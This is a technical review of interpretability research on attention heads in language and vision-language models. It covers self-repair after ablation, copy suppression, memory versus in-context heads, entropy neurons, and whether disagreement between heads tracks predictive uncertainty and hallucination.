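Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text from the models' training data. They replaced a head's output with its output on an unrelated text and compared two changes, the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct contribution to it:

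$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta c^h$$

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct contribution had no clear relation to the effect of removal. A fixed correction factor therefore could not recover a head's importance from its ablation score.

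Part of the repair involves no other head at all. Removing a head often shrinks the divisor in the final normalisation, which enlarges every remaining contribution. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no other component changes its output, then

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta c^h$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on the tokens where that contribution is largest.

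### Spare capacity or released opposition

Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that cancel part of a head's contribution in a normal forward pass. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head also removes the subtraction. The logit then falls by only $0.3x$, as if something had compensated, even though the model contains no spare copy of the head.

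Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation of self-repair. Instead of deleting a component, they changed its signal in steps. They used neurons that carry about half of a model's true-or-false verdict on a statement, and measured how much each later component $r$ supported the verdict at each signal strength $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it favours neither answer, and at −1 it favours the opposite one. A backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal is weak and only then rise. A component that opposes the signal all along should follow a straight line with a negative slope $\gamma_r$:

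$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Of 81 later components in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes, and the other three did not. The main evidence comes from one true-or-false task and from components chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth. Ahmad and colleagues have a good case that some apparent backups were already active, but they have not yet shown that all of them were.

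Opposition of this kind occurs without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues report that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's outputs in five of seven model families. But they did not find the pattern in GPT-2, the model in which Wang and colleagues first observed self-repair.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed the ten strongest retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL on the indirect-object task, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. About a third of this (0.32) came from heads known to suppress a copied name, which now suppressed it less. Another 0.51 was the net response of all other heads and feed-forward layers, and the rest came from normalisation. This result does not settle the dispute, because the 0.51 could come from components that had been dormant or from ones already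 active.

Repair also depends on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data, at a point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits to the gap between the names. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, did not restore 0.38 of the 0.5 logits. The same ablation score can therefore correspond to quite different direct contributions in small and large models.

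Some functions may have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the circuit for animacy from four models and then repeating the search. The second search found no compact replacement, although it could have missed one spread over many connections.

### Miscounted votes and misleading ablations

A full backup affects both kinds of evidence. In a minimal example, head A contributes 4 to the logit gap in favour of "France". Head B contributes nothing while A is active, but takes over if A is missing.

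| Heads removed | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Probability of "France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 0.982 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 0.982 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0.982 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Counting heads on the ordinary run gives one that supports the prediction and one that is neutral. Removing them one at a time suggests that neither matters, but the prediction depends entirely on having at least one of them.

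GPT-2 Small comes close to this. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers, which lowered the gap between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57. This is a larger share than the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported. Removing the name movers together with their eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Gong and colleagues then tested how well different scores find the eight backups among the other 141 heads. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave an AUROC of 0.603, not far above guessing. Ranking them by how much larger that effect was without the name movers than in the intact model gave 0.941. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage in place of the name movers, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just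 to the size of the disturbance.

They also prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in every measurement of that head in the intact model, including its activation and its single-ablation effect. A count of agreeing heads can likewise include several copies of one signal and leave out a backup that would have kept the prediction the same. Randomly masking heads within one layer, as in the perturbation-based scores discussed earlier, can also miss a dependence on those heads when later layers compensate for the masking.

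There may be no single correct list of heads to count. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, a search for the components behind a behaviour can return structurally different circuits that work equally well. Information about errors can also be spread across many heads, and one error probe discussed below still works without its 50 strongest heads.

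### Heads that share keys and values

In many recent models, some of the overlap is built into the architecture. In grouped-query attention, each head has its own query matrix, but several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. This saves memory, because a model that generates text has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so its heads form groups of four. In the older Llama-2-7B, each of the 32 heads has its own set.

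For head $h$ in group $g$, the attention score becomes

$$s^h_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q^h)\,(x_j W_K^g)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Two heads in the same group can attend to different tokens only if their queries differ. If their attention patterns match, they compute exactly the same mixture of value vectors, which is not true of ordinary heads. Their outputs can still differ because each head has its own output matrix.

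The effective number of heads then needs two correlations. If the errors of heads in the same group of $m$ have a correlation of $r_w$, and those of heads in different groups $r_b$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{H}{1 + (m-1)\,r_w + (H-m)\,r_b}$$

With 32 heads in groups of four, $r_w = 0.5$ and $r_b = 0.1$, the result is 32/5.3, or about 6.0. If every pair had a correlation of 0.1, it would be 7.8. These correlations are invented. Real ones depend on how far apart training drives the queries within a group.

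Shared keys also make it hard to compare raw divergence between such models. If the four heads in each of Llama-3.1-8B's eight groups had the same attention pattern, and the groups attended to entirely different tokens, the between-head divergence would be log 8, or 2.08. With 32 completely separate patterns, it would be log 32, or 3.47. Llama-3.1-8B could therefore have a lower divergence than Llama-2-7B because its heads share keys, even if the two models made equally uncertain predictions.

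Altering a key matrix also affects only one head in an ordinary model but the whole group in a grouped model. When Li and colleagues fixed attention patterns in Qwen3-4B, which uses grouped-query attention, they could drop the query computation for the replaced heads but had to keep the shared keys and values. Averaging the patterns within each group before measuring divergence would make comparisons between models fairer, but it would discard any real differences between heads in a group. Comparing a model's disagreement with its own usual level on similar texts preserves those differences.

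## When heads push against each other, is the model in doubt?

Two heads oppose each other when one raises a token's logit and the other lowers it. This can happen without the model being in doubt, although it looks more like doubt than a difference in attention patterns does, because both heads act on the same token. The best-understood opposing head routinely corrects other heads on all kinds of text. Other heads oppose each other because the prompt contains a real conflict, but even then the model may strongly favour one answer.

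### How copy suppression works

Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, or L10H7 (counting from zero), mainly lowers the logits of words that the model is about to repeat. *Copy Suppression* explains the process using the text "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word already in the text.
2. At the last token, L10H7 picks up this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
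3. Its output lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

The researchers checked the last two steps in the head's weights. They first calculated what L10H7 would add to every logit if it attended to a single token. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. They then gave the head a query representing one predicted token and compared the attention scores of all possible earlier tokens. In 95.7% of cases, the predicted token scored highest.

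To test the explanation on ordinary web text, the researchers limited the head to the behavior the explanation describes. The head could attend only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and could only lower the logits of the tokens it attended to. This reduced version kept 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

The suppression also depends on how strongly earlier layers predict the word. In the indirect-object task, the researchers removed the three name movers that copy "Mary", which left L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, with less to suppress. These two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair that followed. Opposition from L10H7 is therefore likely to be strong when earlier layers confidently predict a repeated word, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from a sign of doubt.

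### Effects on entropy and calibration

Suppression can make a prediction more or less certain, depending on whether it reverses the model's preference or only weakens it. The table gives two invented cases, each with two candidates.

| Candidates | Logit gap before suppression | Gap after | Predictive entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "love" over "war" | 1 | −2 | 0.582 | 0.365 |
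| "Mary" over "John" | 6 | 4 | 0.017 | 0.090 |

In the first case, L10H7 overturns a weak preference for the wrong word and leaves the model more certain. In the second, it slightly weakens a correct prediction.

The researchers subtracted each head's output from the final logits and recalculated the entropy. Most heads lower entropy, but L10H7 raises it the most on average, followed by L11H10 and another head that suppresses tokens.

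*Copy Suppression* also measures overconfidence by comparing the model's calibration curve with that of a model that is always certain. The score is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for complete overconfidence. Most heads raised this score, but L10H7 lowered it. The paper also reports that removing L10H7's direct effect turns the model from net overconfident to net underconfident. This conflicts with the other measurements, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. The paper may have reversed the two states. Either way, the result suggests that this one head has a large effect on calibration.

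### Why models learn to suppress copying

One possible explanation is that L10H7 exists to limit overconfidence. Training penalises a confident error much more than it rewards a little extra confidence in a correct answer. Suppose there are two candidates and the model raises its probability for one from 0.99 to 0.999. If that candidate is correct, the loss falls by 0.009. If it is wrong, the loss rises by 2.3. A head that tempers very confident predictions could therefore reduce the average loss.

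The researchers also offer an explanation in which the effect on calibration is incidental. A word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again, so early heads may learn to copy words too readily, and later heads may develop to correct them. A third theory is that suppression compensates for GPT-2's use of the same matrix to read and predict tokens, which favours repeating the current token. But the researchers also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

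The order in which the heads develop fits the theory about excessive copying. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia models on the indirect-object task at successive points in training. Early on, the models gave the repeated name, "John", a higher probability than the correct one, "Mary". At the lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model gave the correct name the higher probability in only 31.7% of prompts, although its predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving.

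Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the error to a set of heads that copied the repeated name. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the logit gap moved towards the correct name in all four models they tested. The head that would later suppress the repeated name was barely doing so yet, and gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's earlier mention. When they then transplanted this head's final weights into the early versions of three models, the logit gap improved by 35% to 68% as much as it would by the end of training.

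As a head that opposes copying developed in the 160-million-parameter model, the average gap went from 0.75 in favour of the wrong name to 3.79 in favour of the right one.

Suppression does not always respond to another head's output, though. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small model in which a copying head and a suppressing head run in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot respond to the copying head's errors. It slightly adjusts the copying head's effect and seems to help with calibration.

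The neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues studied also routinely opposed each other. They counted a correction at a token whenever the outputs of two neighbouring layers had a cosine below −0.1. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 12.4 corrections at line breaks and 7.6 at the word "sustainability". Each extra 1,000 tokens of context added about one more correction.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that corrections are more common where a token's meaning depends on its context. The marker that opens a text had no corrections, even though the next word is very hard to predict there. High uncertainty can therefore occur without this kind of opposition, although this marker is a special case and the counts cover feed-forward networks as well as heads.

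### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

Some opposition reflects the content of the prompt. Adding "not" to a question, for example, can make its original answer wrong. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies five heads in Gemma 3 12B that help lower the probability of the original answer. Replacing these heads' outputs with their values from the prompt without the negation shifted the model's preference back towards the original answer by 21.4% on a normalised scale, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of heads. The test used only prompts on which the model had handled the negation successfully, so these heads were helping it reach the right answer.

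A conflict between the prompt and what the model learned in training is a more plausible source of doubt. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They tested about 63,000 such pairs of countries and false capitals. They measured each head's contribution to the logit gap between the true and false capitals and found "memory heads", which favour the answer learned in training, and "in-context heads", which favour the one in the prompt.

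In Pythia-1.4B, Yu and colleagues multiplied the value vectors of one memory head by −0.7, which reversed its contribution and made it slightly smaller. Answers that followed the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and answers from memory fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised the share of answers from memory to only 50%. They suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, because feed-forward networks also play a role in recalling facts.

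The memory head specialised in geography. On a broader set of facts, the same change reduced both kinds of answer and produced more answers that matched neither source. A head that represents the model's memory in one conflict may therefore play little part in another.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of facts with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small favoured the false answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts. Several heads strongly favoured "Google", while two, L10H7 and L11H10, strongly favoured "Apple". These two heads, known for copy suppression, supplied about 70% of the heads' total contribution in favour of the stored fact.

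L10H7 and L11H10 favoured "Apple" by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit, rather than by raising the logit of "Apple". The apparent competition between memory and the prompt is therefore largely between copying and the suppression of copying. The suppressing heads usually didn't lower the false answer's logit enough to stop the model from predicting it.

If these heads suppress copying in general, they should also oppose copying a true statement from the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) makes this prediction and suggests that the heads have only a limited ability to single out false statements. Their opposition would then show that the model is about to repeat something, but not whether it's true.

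### When the balance does predict a close call

Ortu and colleagues strengthened the suppression of the false answer by multiplying L10H7's and L11H10's attention to it by five. GPT-2 Small then chose the stored fact in about 50% of prompts, up from 4%. Changing the wording of the prompt had a similar effect. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" The average logits of the two answers became almost equal, and GPT-2 Small chose the stored fact 2,158 times and the false answer 2,171 times. With the repeated sentence, it chose the stored fact only 5% of the time.

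An even split over thousands of prompts does not show that each prompt was a close call. The model could have strongly preferred the stored fact on half of them and the false answer on the rest, and the averages would still be equal. A particular prompt is a close call only if the contributions of all components, including the feed-forward networks, nearly cancel.

The balance between two candidates reflects the model's overall uncertainty only if they also have most of the probability. At the low point Dahiya and Blondin describe, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. The other 96% went to other tokens, so the balance between the names gives almost no information about the model's overall uncertainty.

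When both conditions hold, the final logits already show that the choice is close. The individual heads also show how easily it could change, because a close choice is more fragile when large contributions oppose each other. Suppose some heads contribute a total of 10 in favour of "Apple" and others 9.8 in favour of "Google". With no other influences, "Apple" has a probability of 0.55. If the heads behind "Apple" become 5% weaker, its probability drops to 0.43 and the answer changes. If instead the only contribution is 0.2 in favour of "Apple", its probability is still 0.55, but weakening that contribution by 5% makes almost no difference.

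This analysis is harder to apply to newer models. Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the main results in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B, but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off its one strong in-context head, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the stored fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. More heads may share the task in that model, or logit contributions may fail to identify the heads responsible.

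Even in GPT-2 Small, boosting the two suppressing heads worked best for topics such as cars and computers, where many prompts contain the answer in the product name, as in "Honda Aviator". For most other topics, the model still usually chose the false answer. A balance measured with a fixed list of heads could therefore predict near-ties between the answers for one topic but not another.

### Heads linked to abandoning a correct answer

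Heads may also contribute to doubt that a model expresses in words. In *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*, researchers hid a fact in a long text and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about it. They then asked whether it was sure and told it to reply only "yes" or "no". A "no" after a correct answer counted as unwanted uncertainty.

They first tested whether retrieval heads keep the model committed to its answer. Masking up to 30 of the top retrieval heads reduced the "yes" replies about as much as masking random heads, so retrieval heads did not seem to play a special role. They then looked for heads that often attended most strongly to the words "yes" or "no" when the model wrongly abandoned its answer. They masked the highest-scoring heads and repeated the test 400 times using five new facts.

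| Heads masked | "Yes" replies after a correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| 5 | 82.5% |
| 10 | 78.0% |
| 15 | 72.8% |
| 20 | 54.0% |

Masking five heads prevented almost half of the unwanted reversals, but masking 20 made the model less stable than before. Masking just two selected heads raised the share of "yes" replies to 72.3%.

Masking might simply have made the model more likely to say "yes". As a control, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the conversation, so that the right reply was "no". The model replied "no" every time, with or without masking. This is evidence against a strong bias towards "yes", but the inserted answers may have been so easy to reject that a moderate bias would not have shown up.

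Results on other question sets suggest some bias. With the heads masked, the model kept its correct answers more often on easy questions but less often on difficult mathematics questions. It also kept its wrong answers slightly more often. The heads may therefore contribute to both useful and unwanted doubt.

The masking test is good evidence that a few heads affect whether this model stands by its answer. The researchers chose those heads by where they attended and did not test whether their logit contributions opposed those of other heads, so the test is not evidence that disagreement among heads causes doubt. A "yes" or "no" in reply to a challenge also differs from the model's original confidence in its answer, because the challenge may have changed the reply.

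### How neurons change confidence after the heads have run

A model can also become less confident without any change in its heads. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies entropy neurons, which are units in the last feed-forward network that change the spread of the probabilities but rarely the top prediction. These neurons have large output weights but write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.

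They lengthen the final vector, so the final normalisation shrinks all the logits towards one another. This makes the probabilities more even but leaves the ranking of the tokens almost the same.

Suppose the final vector is (3, 0), only its first coordinate affects the logits, and the logit gap between the two candidates is 4. The leading candidate has a probability of 0.982, and the predictive entropy is 0.090. An entropy neuron then adds (0, 4). The vector's length grows from 3 to 5, so the gap shrinks to 4 × 3/5 = 2.4. The leading candidate's probability falls to 0.917, and the entropy rises to 0.286.

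The normalisation also reduces each head's logit contribution to three fifths of its former size, so the variance of those contributions falls to 36% of what it was, even though the model's entropy has more than tripled. The heads' attention patterns do not change, because every head has already run. In this case, one measure of head disagreement falls as uncertainty rises, and the other stays the same.

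To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average value and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the test with the normalisation divisor held constant. This removed much of the effect of the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. The divisor accounted for about 80% of entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma models.

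Baroni and colleagues found further evidence by removing the normalisation layers from GPT-2 models. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest of these neurons changed the entropy much more than the loss. Models without normalisation were overconfident, as one would expect if the neurons no longer worked. But this explained only part of the difference between the models, because a gap of about 2% in loss remained after the researchers matched their entropies.

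Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which regulate confidence by raising or lowering each token's logit according to how common the token is in the training data. Pushing the prediction towards those frequencies makes the model less confident, since it falls back on them when the context offers little help.

However, entropy neurons do respond to attention heads. When a passage repeats, induction heads help the model predict the next token with high confidence. Stolfo and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 Small, using 100-token passages that were each followed by an exact copy. One entropy neuron became much more active during the copy. When they held its activation at its average from the first passage, predictive entropy fell by up to 70%, which shows that the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence in the repetition. On naturally repeated phrases, entropy fell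 by up to 20%.

They then forced the three strongest induction heads to attend only to the first token, which effectively switched them off. Disabling the strongest one reduced the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Disabling the other two as well brought it close to its level before the repetition began. Disabling comparable non-induction heads had little effect.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the strongest induction head's output with its average over repeated passages. This removed information about which token to copy but kept any general signal that the text was repeating. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to the general signal. That signal seems to reach it indirectly, through later heads and feed-forward networks. The heads therefore affect the model's confidence by detecting repetition,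 not by disagreeing.

Entropy neurons may also limit copying when the prompt contradicts a stored fact. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", fixing the entropy neurons' activations at their averages. In Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the stored fact switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% when random neurons were fixed instead. Only 0.4% of the answers that had matched the stored fact switched to the prompt's answer. That small effect fits neurons that mainly adjust confidence and change the answer only when the leading candidates are close.

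## Does disagreement rise when the model is uncertain?

Heads can disagree for many reasons unrelated to uncertainty, but they could still tend to disagree more when a model is unsure. In the most direct test so far, Li and colleagues found that between-head divergence and predictive entropy rise together when vision-language models describe images. No one appears to have published the same comparison for a text-only model.

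### Divergence and entropy in image captions

Li and colleagues used photographs from COCO, a collection with annotations for 80 kinds of object, and mainly studied LLaVA-1.5-7B. They labelled the object words in the model's captions using CHAIR, which counts a word as a hallucination if the photograph's annotations don't include that object.

The model processes an image as a sequence of patches, which its heads can attend to like words. For each labelled word, the researchers took the attention $a^h_i$ that head $h$ gave to each patch $i$ and rescaled it to add up to 1 over the image:

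$$p^h_i = \frac{a^h_i}{\sum_k a^h_k}$$

They then calculated how much these patterns diverged between heads in each layer and averaged the divergence over all layers. They sorted the words by divergence, split them into groups and compared the groups' average predictive entropy, separately for real and hallucinated objects.

Entropy tended to rise with divergence for both real and hallucinated object words. Hallucinated words had higher entropy than real ones throughout, and the hallucination rate also rose with divergence. The separate results are the strongest part of this evidence, because mixing the two groups cannot explain a rise within each one. Mixing would be enough to produce a correlation in the combined data if hallucinated words had both more disagreement and more entropy.

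The strength of the link is harder to judge. Li and colleagues report a positive correlation with small p-values, but they give no coefficient in the text or appendix, and they show the groups' hallucination rates only in a bar chart. In a large sample, even a very weak correlation has a small p-value. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 6,239 labelled object words from the same model's captions of 2,000 images. With that many words, a correlation of 0.033 would have a p-value below 0.01, although divergence would explain only about 0.1% of the variance in entropy.

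Group averages can also make a weak link look strong. Suppose words are split into ten groups ordered by divergence, and average entropy rises steadily from 0.9 in the first group to 1.1 in the last, while entropy within each group has a standard deviation of 0.5. A chart of the averages would show a steady rise, but the correlation between a word's group and its entropy would be only 0.13. Divergence would be almost useless for judging how uncertain the model was about any one word.

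### What else changes during a caption

Li and colleagues do not report whether the link survives controls for a word's position in the caption, the total attention to the image, the entropy within each head or the choice of word. Their other results make position a serious concern. As a caption gets longer, the models give less attention to the image, and hallucinations cluster late in the caption, where that attention is low. If divergence and predictive entropy both tend to be higher late in a caption, position alone could link them, as in this invented example with 200 words:

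| Position in caption | Divergence | Number of words | Average predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | Low | 80 | 0.5 |
| First half | High | 20 | 0.5 |
| Second half | Low | 20 | 1.0 |
| Second half | High | 80 | 1.0 |

Within each half of the caption, divergence makes no difference to entropy. But across the whole caption, average entropy is 0.6 for words with low divergence and 0.9 for words with high divergence.

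When heads attend less to the image, the rescaling can also raise the measured divergence. Suppose one head puts 60% of its attention on the image, all of it on a bus, and another puts 1% on the image, all of it on the sky. After rescaling, both patterns count equally and their divergence is maximal, even though the second head barely attends to the image. As more heads shift their attention away from the image, patterns like the second head's can make up more of the measured disagreement.

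Total attention to the image also helps detect hallucinations on its own. Jiang and colleagues summed it over layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaging over heads, and used it to separate real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC of about 0.74. Hallucinations may therefore rise with divergence partly because attention to the image falls.

Comparisons of head disagreement need to control for within-head entropy, because its mean and the divergence between heads cannot add up to more than the logarithm of the number of patches. Heads that spread their attention widely therefore have less room to disagree. Li and colleagues also found that the head-averaged attention had higher entropy for hallucinated objects, but that measure combines within-head entropy with disagreement between heads. The direction of such effects may also depend on the task. *C³PO* (2026) reports a test of three multimodal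 models on two kinds of task. In five of the six combinations, attention entropy in the middle layers was significantly higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

Which words are compared also matters. CHAIR labels only objects, so the comparison at least excludes words such as "the", which are often easy to predict and don't correspond to anything in the image. But objects differ in size, and KL divergence doesn't account for relationships between patches, so two heads that attend to different wheels of one bus diverge as much as two that attend to a bus and a tree. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the heads focused on different details of a real bus while staying within its outline. A large object could therefore produce high divergence even when the model is certain what it is. A hallucinated object has no outline in the image, so the heads' attention may scatter whether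 or not the model is confident.

A regression could include all these influences at once:

$$E = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D + \beta_2\,\overline{\mathrm{Ent}} + \beta_3 V + \beta_4 t + w + \varepsilon$$

Here $E$ is predictive entropy, $D$ is between-head divergence, $\overline{\mathrm{Ent}}$ is mean within-head entropy, $V$ is total attention to the image and $t$ is position. The term $w$ gives each object word its own baseline, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. If $\beta_1$ were still clearly positive, disagreement would carry information about uncertainty that the other quantities do not.

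*Role-Break in Attention Heads* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that controlling for position is practical. It studied how each head divides its attention between the image, the prompts and the model's own earlier output, and paired every hallucinated word with the faithful word closest to it in position. Hallucinations came with changes in particular heads, and these changes recurred in separate halves of the data. Removing the normal trend with position altered the paper's two measures of this consistency by only about 0.03, so the changes are not just a by-product of position. However, the paper compared each head with its own usual behaviour instead of with other heads, and it did not test predictive entropy. The direction of the image-attention effect also changed between tasks, so a control for that effect may need a separate estimate for each task.

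### What the correction changes

If making heads agree prevented hallucinations, that would suggest that disagreement helps to cause them. Li and colleagues designed a correction for this purpose, called AFIP (Attention-Focused Approach for Improved Image Perception). In the middle and later layers, it changes each head's attention score $s^h_i$ for image patch $i$ before the softmax:

$$\hat s^h_i = s^h_i + m_i - \alpha v_i$$

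The method first selects the heads that respond most strongly to the image. The term $m_i$ is based on the average absolute value of their scores for the patch, and $v_i$ on how much those absolute values vary. Stronger responses increase a patch's boost, and more variation between heads reduces it. A second component adds image scores from a recent step to counteract fading attention to the image. A gate switches off both components when the model attends much more to the text than to the image.

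The table gives the percentage of captions with at least one hallucinated object.

| Version | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Shikra-7B | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.4 | 62.0 | 28.2 |
| Full correction | 16.8 | 18.0 | 16.6 |
| Without the gate | 22.6 | 27.4 | 22.8 |
| Without recent image scores | 19.3 | 22.6 | 19.1 |
| Without the head-level correction | 49.6 | 46.8 | 25.8 |

Most of the improvement depends on the head-level correction, but this correction has two effects. It makes the heads' attention patterns more similar by adding the same amounts to every head's scores. It also raises attention to the image, because those amounts are generally positive and are added only for image patches.

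A simple case separates the two effects. If the correction added 1 to the score of every patch, the rescaled image patterns and the divergence would stay the same. But a head that had given the image 20% of its attention would now give it 40%. Any drop in hallucinations would be due to the extra attention to the image.

Removing the whole component removes both effects, so the ablation cannot separate their contributions. The variance term is the method's closest equivalent to a direct penalty on disagreement, and changing its weight $\alpha$ made little difference to the results. The component that adds recent image scores also raised attention to the image in all four models for which the researchers report that measurement.

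Some of the improvement may also come from captions that mention fewer objects. If each object independently had a 10% chance of being false, a caption with eight objects would contain at least one false object 57% of the time, compared with 34% for a caption with four. Mentioning fewer objects does not explain all of the improvement, because the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated also fell, from 14.4% to 4.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. But Li and colleagues do not report how many of the objects in the photographs the corrected captions still mention. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, where the model cannot leave objects out, the correction raised average accuracy only from 84.9% to 87.1%.

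An earlier correction by Jiang and colleagues offers a better comparison. Their method boosts each head's image scores by an amount averaged over all heads. They compared it with a method that boosts each head according to its own scores only, applied to the same layers. These are again percentages of captions with a hallucinated object:

| Model | Original | Boost from each head's own scores | Boost averaged over heads |
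|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.0 | 26.6 | 25.0 |
| Shikra-7B | 57.6 | 45.8 | 23.8 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 31.8 | 30.2 | 21.4 |

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model on which Li and colleagues based most of their case about disagreement, almost all of the reduction is possible without combining information across heads. On the other two models, averaging over heads made a large difference. That could mean that agreement matters more in them, but the comparison does not hold total attention to the image constant, so the averaged boost may just have been stronger.

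To isolate disagreement, an experiment could keep each head's total attention to the image, $V^h$, fixed and gradually replace the head's own pattern with the average pattern $\bar p$:

$$\tilde a^h_i = V^h\big[(1-\lambda)\,p^h_i + \lambda\,\bar p_i\big]$$

At $\lambda = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\lambda = 1$ all heads in a layer divide their image attention the same way, so the divergence is zero. If predictive entropy fell as $\lambda$ rose, disagreement would probably be contributing to the uncertainty. Li and colleagues report hallucination rates after their correction but not predictive entropy, so their experiment does not show whether the model became more certain.

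### Two theorems about generalisation

Li and colleagues also argue from theory that differences between heads harm a model's ability to generalise. Their first theorem concerns Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. Lower complexity guarantees a smaller gap between performance on training data and on new data. For a simplified one-layer transformer with $H$ heads and $n$ training examples, they give the bound

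$$\frac{C}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{H\bar b^2 + \sum_{h=1}^{H}(b_h-\bar b)^2}$$

where $C$ collects constants that do not depend on the individual heads. The number $b_h$ is the product of two upper limits, one on the size of the head's value matrix and one on the size of its combined query and key matrix. The average of these numbers is $\bar b$. The researchers point out that the bound is lowest when all the $b_h$ are equal, and conclude that more varied attention patterns weaken generalisation.

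That conclusion does not follow, because $b_h$ describes a head's weights, not its attention on a particular input. Two heads with equally large matrices can attend to entirely different patches. The values of $b_h$ are also the same whether or not the model is sure of a word, so they cannot explain why disagreement would rise with uncertainty.

Equal values of $b_h$ across heads give the lowest bound only if the average $\bar b$ stays fixed. The expression under the square root is the sum of the squares $b_h^2$. For two heads with $b_h = 1$, it is 2. If one head's value drops to 0.5, the heads become less alike, but the sum falls to 1.25 and the bound falls too.

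The theorem is also incorrect as stated. As the limit on the query and key matrices shrinks towards zero, so does the bound, which would mean the model loses all ability to fit random labels. But a head whose query and key matrices are zero still attends equally to every token, and the model can use the resulting average to fit labels. The error is in the step of the proof that replaces the sum of the attention weights, which is always 1, with a quantity that can approach zero.

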